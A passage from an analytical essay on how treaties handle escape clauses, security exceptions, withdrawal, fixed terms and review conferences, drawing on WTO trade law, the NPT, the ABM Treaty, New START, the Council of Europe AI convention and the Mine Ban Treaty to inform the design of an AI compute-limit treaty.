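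The United States tested these rules in March 2002 by imposing safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. President Bush lifted the tariffs that December, 21 months after imposing them.

### How much an escape should cost

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why a government should face a penalty for using an escape clause. In the model, two countries do best if both keep their tariffs low, but each is tempted to raise its own. The temptation varies unpredictably from year to year with domestic politics. A country can keep its promise of low tariffs, break it and end the agreement, or raise its tariff under the escape clause, accept a penalty and return to the agreement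 the next year.

In a simplified example of how the penalty works, each country gains 1 by raising its tariff in an ordinary year and 5 in a crisis year, which happens one year in ten. Either way, the other country loses 6. Each country cares half as much about each future year as about the year before it.

If the agreement collapses, both countries raise their tariffs every year and each loses 4.6 a year on average. At these discount rates, those future losses are worth 4.6 today. In a crisis, a country without an escape clause gains 5 by leaving and gives up 4.6, so it leaves. Since either country can have a crisis, the agreement lasts about five years on average.

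Now suppose the countries add an escape clause with a penalty of 2. Occasional escapes reduce each country's payoff by an average of 0.3 a year, so staying in the agreement is worth 4.3 more than letting it collapse. A country in crisis gains the same 5 whether it uses the clause or leaves the agreement. Because the penalty of 2 is smaller than the 4.3 it would lose by leaving, it uses the clause, accepts the penalty and stays in the agreement.

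The penalty has to be between 1 and about 4.1. If it were lower, both countries would escape every year, and if it were higher, a country in crisis would leave the treaty instead of accepting the penalty. In the central bank example, a drafter unsure how hard to make it to overrule the bank should err on the side of too hard, because the finance ministry can't leave the country. That advice doesn't apply here, because a state can leave a treaty.

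The range of workable penalties also shrinks when governments care less about the future. In this example, no penalty works if a country values next year less than about 19 percent as much as this year, and governments in an AI race might be that impatient.

Rosendorff and Milner point out that nobody has to force a country to pay the penalty. A country pays because the others would otherwise treat its tariff as a violation of the agreement. The international institution mainly has to tell everyone whether the country paid.

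The record of GATT fits the prediction that governments use an escape clause more often when they give up less by using it. Governments invoked Article XIX, the safeguard clause, only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They much preferred antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell abroad too cheaply. A government that imposes these duties owes no compensation. In the simplest case, an investigator finds dumping by comparing a product's price in two markets, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Unit 12 Trade Remedies* (2025) explains. When Rosendorff and Milner wrote, governments had invoked the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, asks why governments had not used safeguards at a similar rate.

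Importing governments also avoided the formal procedure by pressing exporters into "voluntary" export restraints. Exporters received some compensation, because selling fewer cars let them charge more for each one.

In the 1990s, negotiators tried to steer governments back to Article XIX. They banned voluntary restraints, which had been an easy alternative to safeguards, and added the three-year wait before retaliation, which reduced the penalty for using safeguards. This worked only partly. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, counts no more than 170 safeguard actions since 1995, against almost 2,200 antidumping actions. Safeguards did rise to roughly 11 a year, from about 3 a year in the decade before, but the WTO also had more members than GATT, so the reduced penalty may not explain much of the increase. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff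 in trade agreements* adds that WTO judges have overturned many safeguards, and argues that the lack of a usable escape has made it harder to keep the major trading countries cooperating.

An AI treaty with an onerous escape clause could have the same problem. If a state could suspend its compute limit only on onerous terms but could easily reclassify training runs as "research", it would reclassify many of them.

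### Testing whether flexibility helps

A government that knows it can escape a commitment may promise more, or it may promise the same and deliver less. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this with GATT's antidumping clause. A country can use the clause only if it has the domestic laws and officials to run investigations, so they compared countries that had such a system with countries that didn't.

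A government that already plans to open its markets has more reason to pass an antidumping law, so simply comparing countries with and without one would be misleading. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore modelled the decision to adopt the law as well as its apparent effects. They found that countries with an antidumping system were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. Kucik later estimated the reduction in tariffs charged at 30 percent for the average member, which would turn a 10 percent tariff into a 7 percent one.

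This is decent evidence that escape clauses help, provided the adoption decision was modelled correctly. Antidumping duties can also offset the lower tariffs. Kucik cites estimates that an antidumping action cuts the value of the targeted imports by a third to a half. He replies that American antidumping reduces the country's overall trade by only about 2 percent, while joining the WTO raises a country's trade by about 40 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of flexibility, since countries would presumably gain something from membership even without antidumping.

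Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, studied 587 regional and bilateral trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They found that agreements that liberalized more also contained more escape clauses, and that agreements with more escape clauses put more conditions on using them, such as limits on how long a duty can last. They don't claim to know whether flexibility makes ambitious agreements possible or ambitious agreements lead worried industries to demand flexibility. Either explanation suggests that a demanding AI treaty will need an escape clause with carefully negotiated conditions.

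Kucik's study of 330 agreements suggests that industries competing with imports want a loose clause that lets their own government escape its commitments, while exporters want a strict one that binds foreign governments. In AI, a developer close to the compute limit would probably lobby for a loose clause at home and a strict one abroad.

Rosendorff and Milner thought escape clauses were rarer in arms control than in trade because domestic lobbies cared less about arms control. (Several arms control treaties instead let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events".) By that reasoning, an AI treaty should be more likely to have an escape clause, as trade agreements do, since AI companies are rich, politically active and would bear much of the cost. But countries tolerate one another's trade safeguards because each expects to need one eventually. If suspending a compute limit once could put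 one state permanently ahead, its rival would have no reason to accept the suspension in exchange for being allowed to do the same later.

### Who judges a security claim

GATT's national security exception, Article XXI, is much less demanding than its safeguard provisions. A government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action concerns nuclear materials or arms and military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The government owes no compensation, faces no time limit and can keep sensitive information to itself.

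Governments disagreed for decades about how much the words "it considers" cover. The United States holds that they cover everything, so no outsider can review a government's security claim. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of shoes and boots, saying it needed a shoe industry in case of war. Other members were sceptical, but none obtained a ruling, and Sweden dropped most of the limits two years later.

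The first ruling came in April 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security claim. The panel disagreed and divided the question into parts:

- The panel decides for itself whether there is a war or emergency. Ordinary political or economic disputes don't count.
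- The government decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith. The less the emergency resembles a war, the more precisely it has to explain them.
- The government decides what is necessary, but the action must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia still won. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, and considered it irrelevant who was responsible. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is stricter, because it bars a state from invoking a fundamental change of circumstances that resulted from its own breach of an obligation to another party to the treaty.

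A government can still fail this test, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020, when another panel applied it to a similar clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency but found no plausible connection between it and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

The United States lost under the same clause in December 2022. In March 2018 it had imposed new tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that excess production abroad threatened industries its military needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. The panels found that the excess production was not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations.

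The US government rejected the rulings, said it would keep the tariffs, and appealed in January 2023. It had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and the body had lacked enough judges to hear a case since December 2019. A ruling under appeal isn't binding, so the four countries never obtained the right to retaliate. In June 2025 the United States raised both tariffs to 50 percent for most countries.

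Some countries had retaliated in 2018 without waiting for a ruling. They argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, which would have entitled them to respond. In 2023, panels rejected that argument in cases the United States brought against China and Türkiye, because the United States had never invoked Article XIX.

The United States protected the same industry twice, and the legal justification mattered a great deal. The 2002 tariffs, imposed as a safeguard, required an injury investigation and ended within two years under the threat of retaliation. The later tariffs were imposed as a security measure and were still rising after seven years. It also matters that the Appellate Body was working in 2003 and that the presidents were different, but this is what Rosendorff and Milner would predict when an agreement offers two ways to suspend a commitment and one carries almost no penalty.

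A state could even more easily claim security grounds for suspending an AI treaty. A panel could establish from public facts that Russia and Ukraine were in conflict, but it would struggle to verify that a rival was six months from a dangerous model if the only evidence was secret.

### AI laws that leave security out

The EU AI Act avoids this argument by excluding AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them (Article 2(3)). An intelligence service can therefore build a face-recognition tool and use it indefinitely without claiming an emergency.

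The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under the Act's recitals, the same tool has to comply if the police later use it to find burglars, even temporarily. A system sold for both civilian and military use must comply too. Outsiders may still struggle to enforce this boundary, because nobody has to register the tool while it is exempt.

An exclusion can also be challenged in court. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies even when a government makes phone companies hand over data for national security. The AI Act's drafters seem to have tried to prevent a similar ruling by making the exclusion apply to any type of organisation.

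The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, also used exclusions in its Framework Convention on AI. The Convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by giving people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Article 3 narrows this in several ways:

- National defence is outside the Convention altogether.
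- A state doesn't have to apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these should still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly outside too, unless testing could itself interfere with people's rights.

"Related to" is much looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". A border agency could probably argue that a system for screening travellers is related to national security even if the agency mostly uses it to find expired visas.

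Exclusions make a treaty easier to join because a government can promise its military and intelligence agencies that nothing will change for them. The Convention's signatories include the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, which all have large security establishments. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, the news site Meta.mk reported that its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed states' freedom to adapt the Convention to their own systems. It's hard to know how many states would have signed a stricter text.

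How much an exclusion weakens credibility depends on who is meant to rely on the promise. A job applicant assessed by a public employer's software loses little if the army is exempt, but a rival state worried about a military AI project gets no reassurance. With an exception, the promise would at least cover the project by default, and the state invoking the exception would announce when the promise stopped applying. The rival could then ask for reasons and prepare.

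Exceptions can do more damage to the rest of a treaty than exclusions. American steel tariffs broke promises that other countries had made concessions to get, whereas no country makes concessions in return for something a treaty openly excludes. A narrow exclusion is so a reasonable choice for a law on hiring software, but in a compute limit meant to stop a race between states, it would exempt the projects that most need limiting. States would do better there with an exception that required advance notice, ended after a fixed time and let the other parties raise their own limits by the same amount. They would still need a way to detect a state that used the exception without saying so.

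### Easy to leave, hard to amend

The Convention opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since it met those requirements. The EU became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

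The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, it could not have bound anyone before February 2027. No EU country has signed separately, so the three member states will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

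Article 28 of the Convention lets any party, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must then approve it, and every party must accept it before it takes effect for any of them. This is stricter than the default in the Vienna Convention, which would let an amendment bind only the parties that accept it. Leaving is easier, because Article 35 lets a party denounce the Convention at any time without giving a reason, and the party stops being bound three to four months later.

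One party can block a change that all the others want, and a party that wants a change must either persuade all the others or leave. This arrangement would suit a treaty that seldom needs updating. The Convention may be such a treaty, since it sets out general principles and contains no numbers that could go out of date.

The parties left themselves more discretion over private companies. Each must address the risks from companies' use of AI, but chooses how in a declaration that it can amend at any time. Norway declared that it would apply the Convention's main chapters to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the chapters by implementing the AI Act. When it ratified the Convention in May, it was about to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, and the Omnibus that postponed them took effect ten weeks later. A treaty commitment that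 a party carries out through its own statute doesn't make that statute much harder to change.

### Principles first, limits later

A framework convention sets general duties and regular meetings, and leaves specific limits to later protocols, which are separate treaties that each party can join or refuse. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. In 1985 they agreed to little more than research and cooperation, and two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. They have used the same structure for climate change and some weapons.

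The Council of Europe has added a protocol to a convention quickly at least once. It opened its convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in April 1997, weeks after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. By January 1998 it had added a protocol banning human cloning. If the states had waited to settle every question about biomedicine, they would have had no convention to attach the ban to.

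This approach suits a technology whose dangers are still unclear. States can start reporting to one another before they agree on limits, and a few reluctant parties can't block a protocol for everyone else. AI red lines would be a natural subject for a protocol. Under Article 16 of the Convention, each party only has to assess for itself whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

The disadvantage of leaving binding limits to a later protocol is that the states whose participation matters most may not join it. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, and Canada ratified the protocol but later withdrew. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed even the framework convention on biomedicine. Signing a framework can also relieve the pressure on governments to accept real limits.

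Protocols also take time to ratify. The cloning ban took effect in March 2001, more than three years after it opened for signature. The delay was tolerable because nobody was close to cloning a person, but AI developers release more capable models every few months.

A protocol limiting training compute would also fit awkwardly under this Convention. Article 3 mostly excludes training, because it happens before a system is available for use, and it also excludes national defence. States could write a protocol that went further than the Convention, but they would have to reopen the question of military AI, which the exclusions had let them avoid.

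## Arms control treaties: fixed terms, review conferences and withdrawal

Governments kept national defence out of the Council of Europe's AI convention, but they have accepted limits on their own weapons for more than a century. The most widely joined treaty on nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) had nuclear weapons before the treaty and must pursue disarmament under Article VI. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

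The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with a fixed term, became permanent, and has had a review conference every five years. It also has a withdrawal clause that one state has used.

### Why the first term was 25 years

The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 would both have made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and several European governments objected. Onderco reports in *Networked Nonproliferation* that a West German official feared the treaty would stop his country's industry from keeping up with modern technology. The Swiss thought a permanent promise was hardly conceivable in a field developing so quickly. Italy's delegate warned against an "iron corset" that might burst because nobody could adjust it. Negotiators of an AI treaty will probably hear the same objections.

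Italy proposed a term for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that would renew automatically unless a state chose to leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the superpowers settled on 25 years, perhaps because the nuclear age was then about 25 years old. After that, a majority of the parties would decide at a conference whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Their decision would bind every party, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it and needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, among others.

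The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* why states might want a limited term. When they sign a treaty, they often don't know who will benefit most from it. A limited term lets them renegotiate after they have learned this from experience. The less they know at the start, the more useful this is.

Suppose a treaty benefits two states by a total of 2 a year for 25 years. One of them will gain 6 a year and the other will lose 4, but neither knows which it will be. If they can't change the treaty, the unlucky state loses 100. Now suppose the treaty ends after five years, when both know who is losing, and they agree to split the gain equally from then on. The lucky state accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. The unlucky state loses 20 in the first five years and earns it back over the next 20 years. Each state gains 25 on average under either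 arrangement, but the shorter term removes the risk of losing 100, which might persuade a cautious state to sign.

Koremenos adds that noise, or variation in outcomes that the treaty didn't cause, makes renegotiation less valuable. If outside events typically moved a state's results by 20 a year, its five-year average would be off by about 9, almost as much as the difference of 10 between winning and losing. After 25 years the error would be about 4. States may therefore need a longer first term to learn whether they are winning or losing when outside events matter a lot. About half of international security treaties have a limited term, and those terms average five years, according to figures from Koremenos that Onderco cites, so the NPT's 25-year first term was unusually long.

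### The bargain of 1995

By 1995, the European allies that had insisted on a limited term for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer wanted one. This fits Koremenos's argument, since they had used the first 25 years to find out whether they could do without nuclear weapons. But they had learned as much about US support as about the treaty. The United States had given them conventional military aid and promised to defend them. Nuclear weapons had also become less acceptable to the public in countries such as Germany.

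Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, had learned not to expect the nuclear-weapon states to disarm quickly. Some wanted to use the treaty's renewal to keep pressing them to do so. A "green-light" extension would have continued the treaty for successive fixed periods only if the parties voted for each one. Under a "red-light" extension, each new period would have begun automatically unless they voted to stop it. A third proposal would have made the extension conditional on disarmament.

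The United States campaigned for permanence and got it. In May 1995, 174 parties accepted a package without a vote, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995) contains four parts:

- The treaty would continue indefinitely.
- The parties would prepare more thoroughly for review conferences, which would set future goals as well as assess the past.
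- The parties adopted a set of disarmament objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early completion of talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and continued efforts to reduce arsenals.
- A separate resolution endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

The non-nuclear states made a permanent concession that took effect immediately, and they received mostly political promises in return. This created a time inconsistency, because the nuclear-weapon states had good reason to make the promises before the decision but less reason to keep them afterwards. The Acronym Institute reported that Iran's ambassador called the result "conditional indefinite extension", but breaking the conditions would not end the extension.

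The non-nuclear states' bargaining position wasn't very strong. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, told delegates that a majority for extension already existed, according to the verbatim record published by the United Nations (1995). A threat to let the treaty expire would also have been hard to believe, since most non-nuclear states would have had more to fear from their neighbours without it. So the promises mostly secured agreement without a vote. This mattered because the treaty would have looked fragile if a large minority had voted against making it permanent. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* argues that the parties could not have avoided a vote without the Middle East resolution.

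Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Neither the talks on nuclear material nor the plan for a Middle East zone has produced a treaty. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals substantially after 1995, but mainly through agreements with each other.

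### Reviews without a renewal vote

Non-nuclear states should have won more before 1995 than afterwards if the approaching vote gave them leverage, but the record of the review conferences doesn't clearly show this. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* lists agreed declarations in 1975 and 1985 but not in 1980 or 1990. After the treaty became permanent, the parties agreed on final documents in 2000 and 2010 but failed to do so in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026. The difference between two successes out of four before the extension conference and two out of six since is too small to prove much.

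The nuclear-weapon states also made their most detailed disarmament promises in 2000, when they no longer faced a renewal vote. They gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and accepted 13 practical steps. One step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, but 19 months later the United States announced that it was leaving that treaty. A renewal vote may matter less for getting promises than for making states keep them.

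Each failure has had a different immediate cause. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, a dispute that went back to the 1995 bargain. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks. The final draft included a statement that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping. Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft to the parties.

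Apart from the problem with Iran, Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even though they had spent the conference criticizing one another. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists wording that negotiators weakened or dropped, including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle was the non-nuclear states' main answer to the suspicion that they had given away their leverage in 1995.

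The draft would also have set aside time at the next conference to question the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the part on the review process separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected to splitting the package, and the proposal failed too. The conference lost this modest procedural improvement largely because of an argument about Iran.

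Review conferences for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty customarily decide by consensus, so one determined state can block the result. In 1995, however, every state knew that a majority could extend the treaty without its support, which gave it a good reason to negotiate and then join the consensus. An AI treaty could create some of the same pressure by letting a majority decide procedural questions, such as what members must report, when consensus fails.

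A failed review doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the conference. This limits the damage, but it also means that states lose little by refusing to agree. According to the UN's record, the American representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. The next conference is due in 2031.

### Leaving the NPT

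A state that is unhappy with the NPT can leave. The withdrawal clause, Article X(1), appears in full in European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*. A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. (Finke's survey gives the period as six months, but the treaty's text is clear.)

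The withdrawing state judges its own reasons, as the United States says governments may do under the security exception in trade law. No panel can reject those reasons. Iran, for example, could easily describe the attacks on its facilities as extraordinary events. The Security Council can still impose sanctions if it considers a withdrawal a threat to peace, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

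North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993. The IAEA had asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and North Korea complained about the agency's conduct and about American military exercises with South Korea. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended the notice after talks with the United States. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

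Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that states sometimes threaten to leave a treaty to improve their bargaining position. This seems to have worked for North Korea in 1993. The three-month notice period also helped the United States by allowing time for negotiation and setting a deadline.

By January 2003 the 1994 deal had collapsed and North Korea had expelled the inspectors. On 10 January it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many governments still don't accept that North Korea legally left. But it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has not returned to the treaty, so the legal dispute has made little practical difference. At the 2026 conference, negotiators dropped a paragraph on its weapons programme from the final draft, apparently because of Russian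 objections.

The NPT also has no survival clause requiring a departing state to give up what it gained as a member. A country could import civilian nuclear technology, learn to enrich uranium under inspection, and then leave with most of what it needs for a bomb. An AI treaty that gave members access to shared computing power or advanced models would have a similar problem.

### The ABM Treaty and New START

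The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side feared that the other might be tempted to attack first if it could block a retaliatory strike. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He said the treaty stopped the country from developing defences against missiles launched by terrorists or "rogue" states. The withdrawal was partly a correction based on new information, because the negotiators had designed the treaty for a rivalry with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. But the United States also stood to gain most from dropping the limits on missile defence, since Russia could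 not afford a comparable system. The withdrawal clause didn't require anyone to distinguish between these motives.

At first the United States faced few consequences for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia signed a new treaty with it on nuclear reductions in May 2002, during the notice period. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and said that Russia had developed them because of the American withdrawal. If he was telling the truth, much of the harm to the United States came 16 years later, too late to deter a president who will have left office by then.

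New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two presidents extended it in 2021. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice, but neither did.

Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that Putin mainly cited Western support for Ukraine, and that both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, so Russia improvised a way to end the checks while keeping the limits. This was better than abandoning the limits too, although it made Russia's compliance harder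 for the United States to verify.

New START expired in February 2026. Its text didn't allow a second extension, so the United States and Russia would have needed a new agreement even to keep the same terms. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year. At the NPT conference that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer. The United States wanted talks that included China, whose nuclear forces were growing, but China said it had no interest in them.

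Koremenos's argument helps explain why the United States didn't simply want the old terms back. A limit on two countries is less useful to one of them when a third is building up its forces, and the expiry date gave Washington a chance to ask for something better. In her model, the parties use that chance to agree on better terms, but New START expired during a war in Europe, when its parties could barely negotiate, and nothing replaced it. The NPT's first term ended a few years after the Cold War, which was a much better time to ask states for a lasting commitment. Drafters who choose a fixed term can't know whether it will end at a good time to negotiate.

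### How much warning a notice period gives

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 treaties. By Helfer's summary, 60 percent had a withdrawal clause. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. Finke cites the notice periods of 86 agreements, presumably the ones with withdrawal clauses, and the most common periods were twelve and six months.

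Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tended to be longer where treaties dealt with an enforcement problem, meaning that each state would gain by cheating while the others complied. A long notice period reduces the benefit of leaving suddenly, because the others have time to respond. Treaties that dealt with a commitment problem, in which a government might later regret its own promise, were more likely to require a long wait before any state could give notice. The Paris climate agreement, for example, did not allow notice of withdrawal during its first three years.

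These are averages, and Helfer cautions that most treaties in the sample were between two states. The NPT is an exception to the first pattern. It deals with a serious enforcement problem, yet its notice period is three months, shorter than the four months Finke proposes for AI. This may be because a state that fears a neighbour is secretly building a bomb wants to be able to respond quickly. The same fear makes states want long notice from others and short notice for themselves, and a treaty can't easily provide both.

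The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France and Italy. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. A state that wanted to build freely therefore had to accept that its rivals could do the same. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, at the earliest date allowed.

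Japan's first battleship over the old size limit, the *Yamato*, entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The United States installed its first new missile interceptor in Alaska in July 2004, about two and a half years after giving notice under the ABM Treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 45 months after giving one day's notice. In each case, rivals got most of their warning from the time it took to build or test the weapon, rather than from the notice period.

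AI would be different if a departing state already owned the chips. It could prepare its data and software during the notice period, start a training run above the limit the day after, and finish within months. The notice period would then have to provide nearly all the warning. Finke chose four months because an outsider might build a data centre that quickly, but a member that already has one could be ready on the first day. A year would give rivals more time to respond to a departing member but would make it harder for members to respond to an outsider. A treaty could reduce this conflict by letting the remaining parties suspend the limit as soon as the departing state's notice expires, without giving notice of their own.

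### What the parties wanted

Notice periods poorly predict how long these treaties lasted. Any NPT member can leave on three months' notice, but only North Korea has tried in more than half a century. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice and ended after about 14 years. Most NPT members benefit from their neighbours' restraint and never had a realistic nuclear programme to give up, whereas Japan gave notice in 1934 because it wanted a larger fleet than the Washington treaty allowed.

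Enforcement also depends on what powerful states want. Koremenos (2014) observes that governments left punishment provisions out of the NPT but wrote detailed ones for international coffee agreements, and argues that such omissions can be deliberate because states expect to punish violations informally. For an ordinary country considering a bomb, the threat of losing trade, aid or American protection may be much more serious than anything in the treaty's text. This threat works less well against a country as isolated as North Korea, or against the powerful states that would have to do the punishing.

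Still, the clauses made some difference. North Korea's first notice led to a deal that froze its plutonium programme for about eight years. The 25-year term let reluctant European governments join and gave other states one good opportunity to demand something in return for making the treaty permanent. Repeating that opportunity under a green-light system would probably have been unwise. After a second 25-year term, the NPT would have come up for renewal in 2020, between two failed review conferences, and an unsuccessful vote would have ended the obligations of nearly every country.

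A red-light system would have been safer, because the treaty would have continued unless a majority wanted to end it. Finke's proposed AI agreement would instead lapse after five years unless its members agreed on what to do next. If he is right that states need about five years to learn, they could still meet then but keep the existing compute limit while they argue. The United States and China would have to accept in advance that failing to agree leaves them bound, and whichever expected to be ahead by then would be harder to persuade.

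## Landmines and autonomous weapons: bans that states leave and bans they cannot agree

Few states can build a nuclear weapon, but almost any army can buy or make anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. In 1996, governments agreed by consensus on mine rules weak enough for the military powers to accept. A year later, 89 states adopted a total ban without most of those powers. Five member states left the ban between December 2025 and February 2026. In November 2026, the forum that produced the 1996 rules met to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator.

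### Rules by consensus

That forum is the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, which has 128 parties. Like the Council of Europe's AI convention, it is a framework, and separate protocols set the limits on particular weapons. To join, a state must accept at least two protocols, but it can decline the others. There are five so far, the latest from 2003.

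Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, explains that a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. But the conference has to adopt the protocol the same way governments adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single state can block it.

Consensus can produce strong rules. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers had become common in war. Few armies depended on them, so the military powers gave up little by accepting the ban.

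Many armies depended on mines. The CCW's *Final Report of the Review Conference* contains the mine protocol that the parties amended on 3 May 1996. The amended protocol let armies keep using anti-personnel mines that metal detectors could find. Mines outside fenced and marked areas also had to destroy themselves after a time, but a state could delay some of these requirements for nine years.

### A ban made elsewhere

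Frustrated, Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat at the review conference, drafted a total ban of his own. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria then sent its draft around the world, and a core group of friendly states formed to support the process (United Nations, 2010). According to Lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, 97 governments endorsed the Austrian draft as a starting point before 89 states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, less than a year after Axworthy's speech.

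The United States took part in the Oslo negotiations but had no veto. The Arms Control Association reports that the states in favour of a ban overwhelmingly rejected last-minute US amendments, including an exemption from the total ban so that the United States could keep using mines in Korea. The United States also asked for a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw if attacked. When the other states refused, it didn't sign.

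In Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, although they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from part of it when joining.

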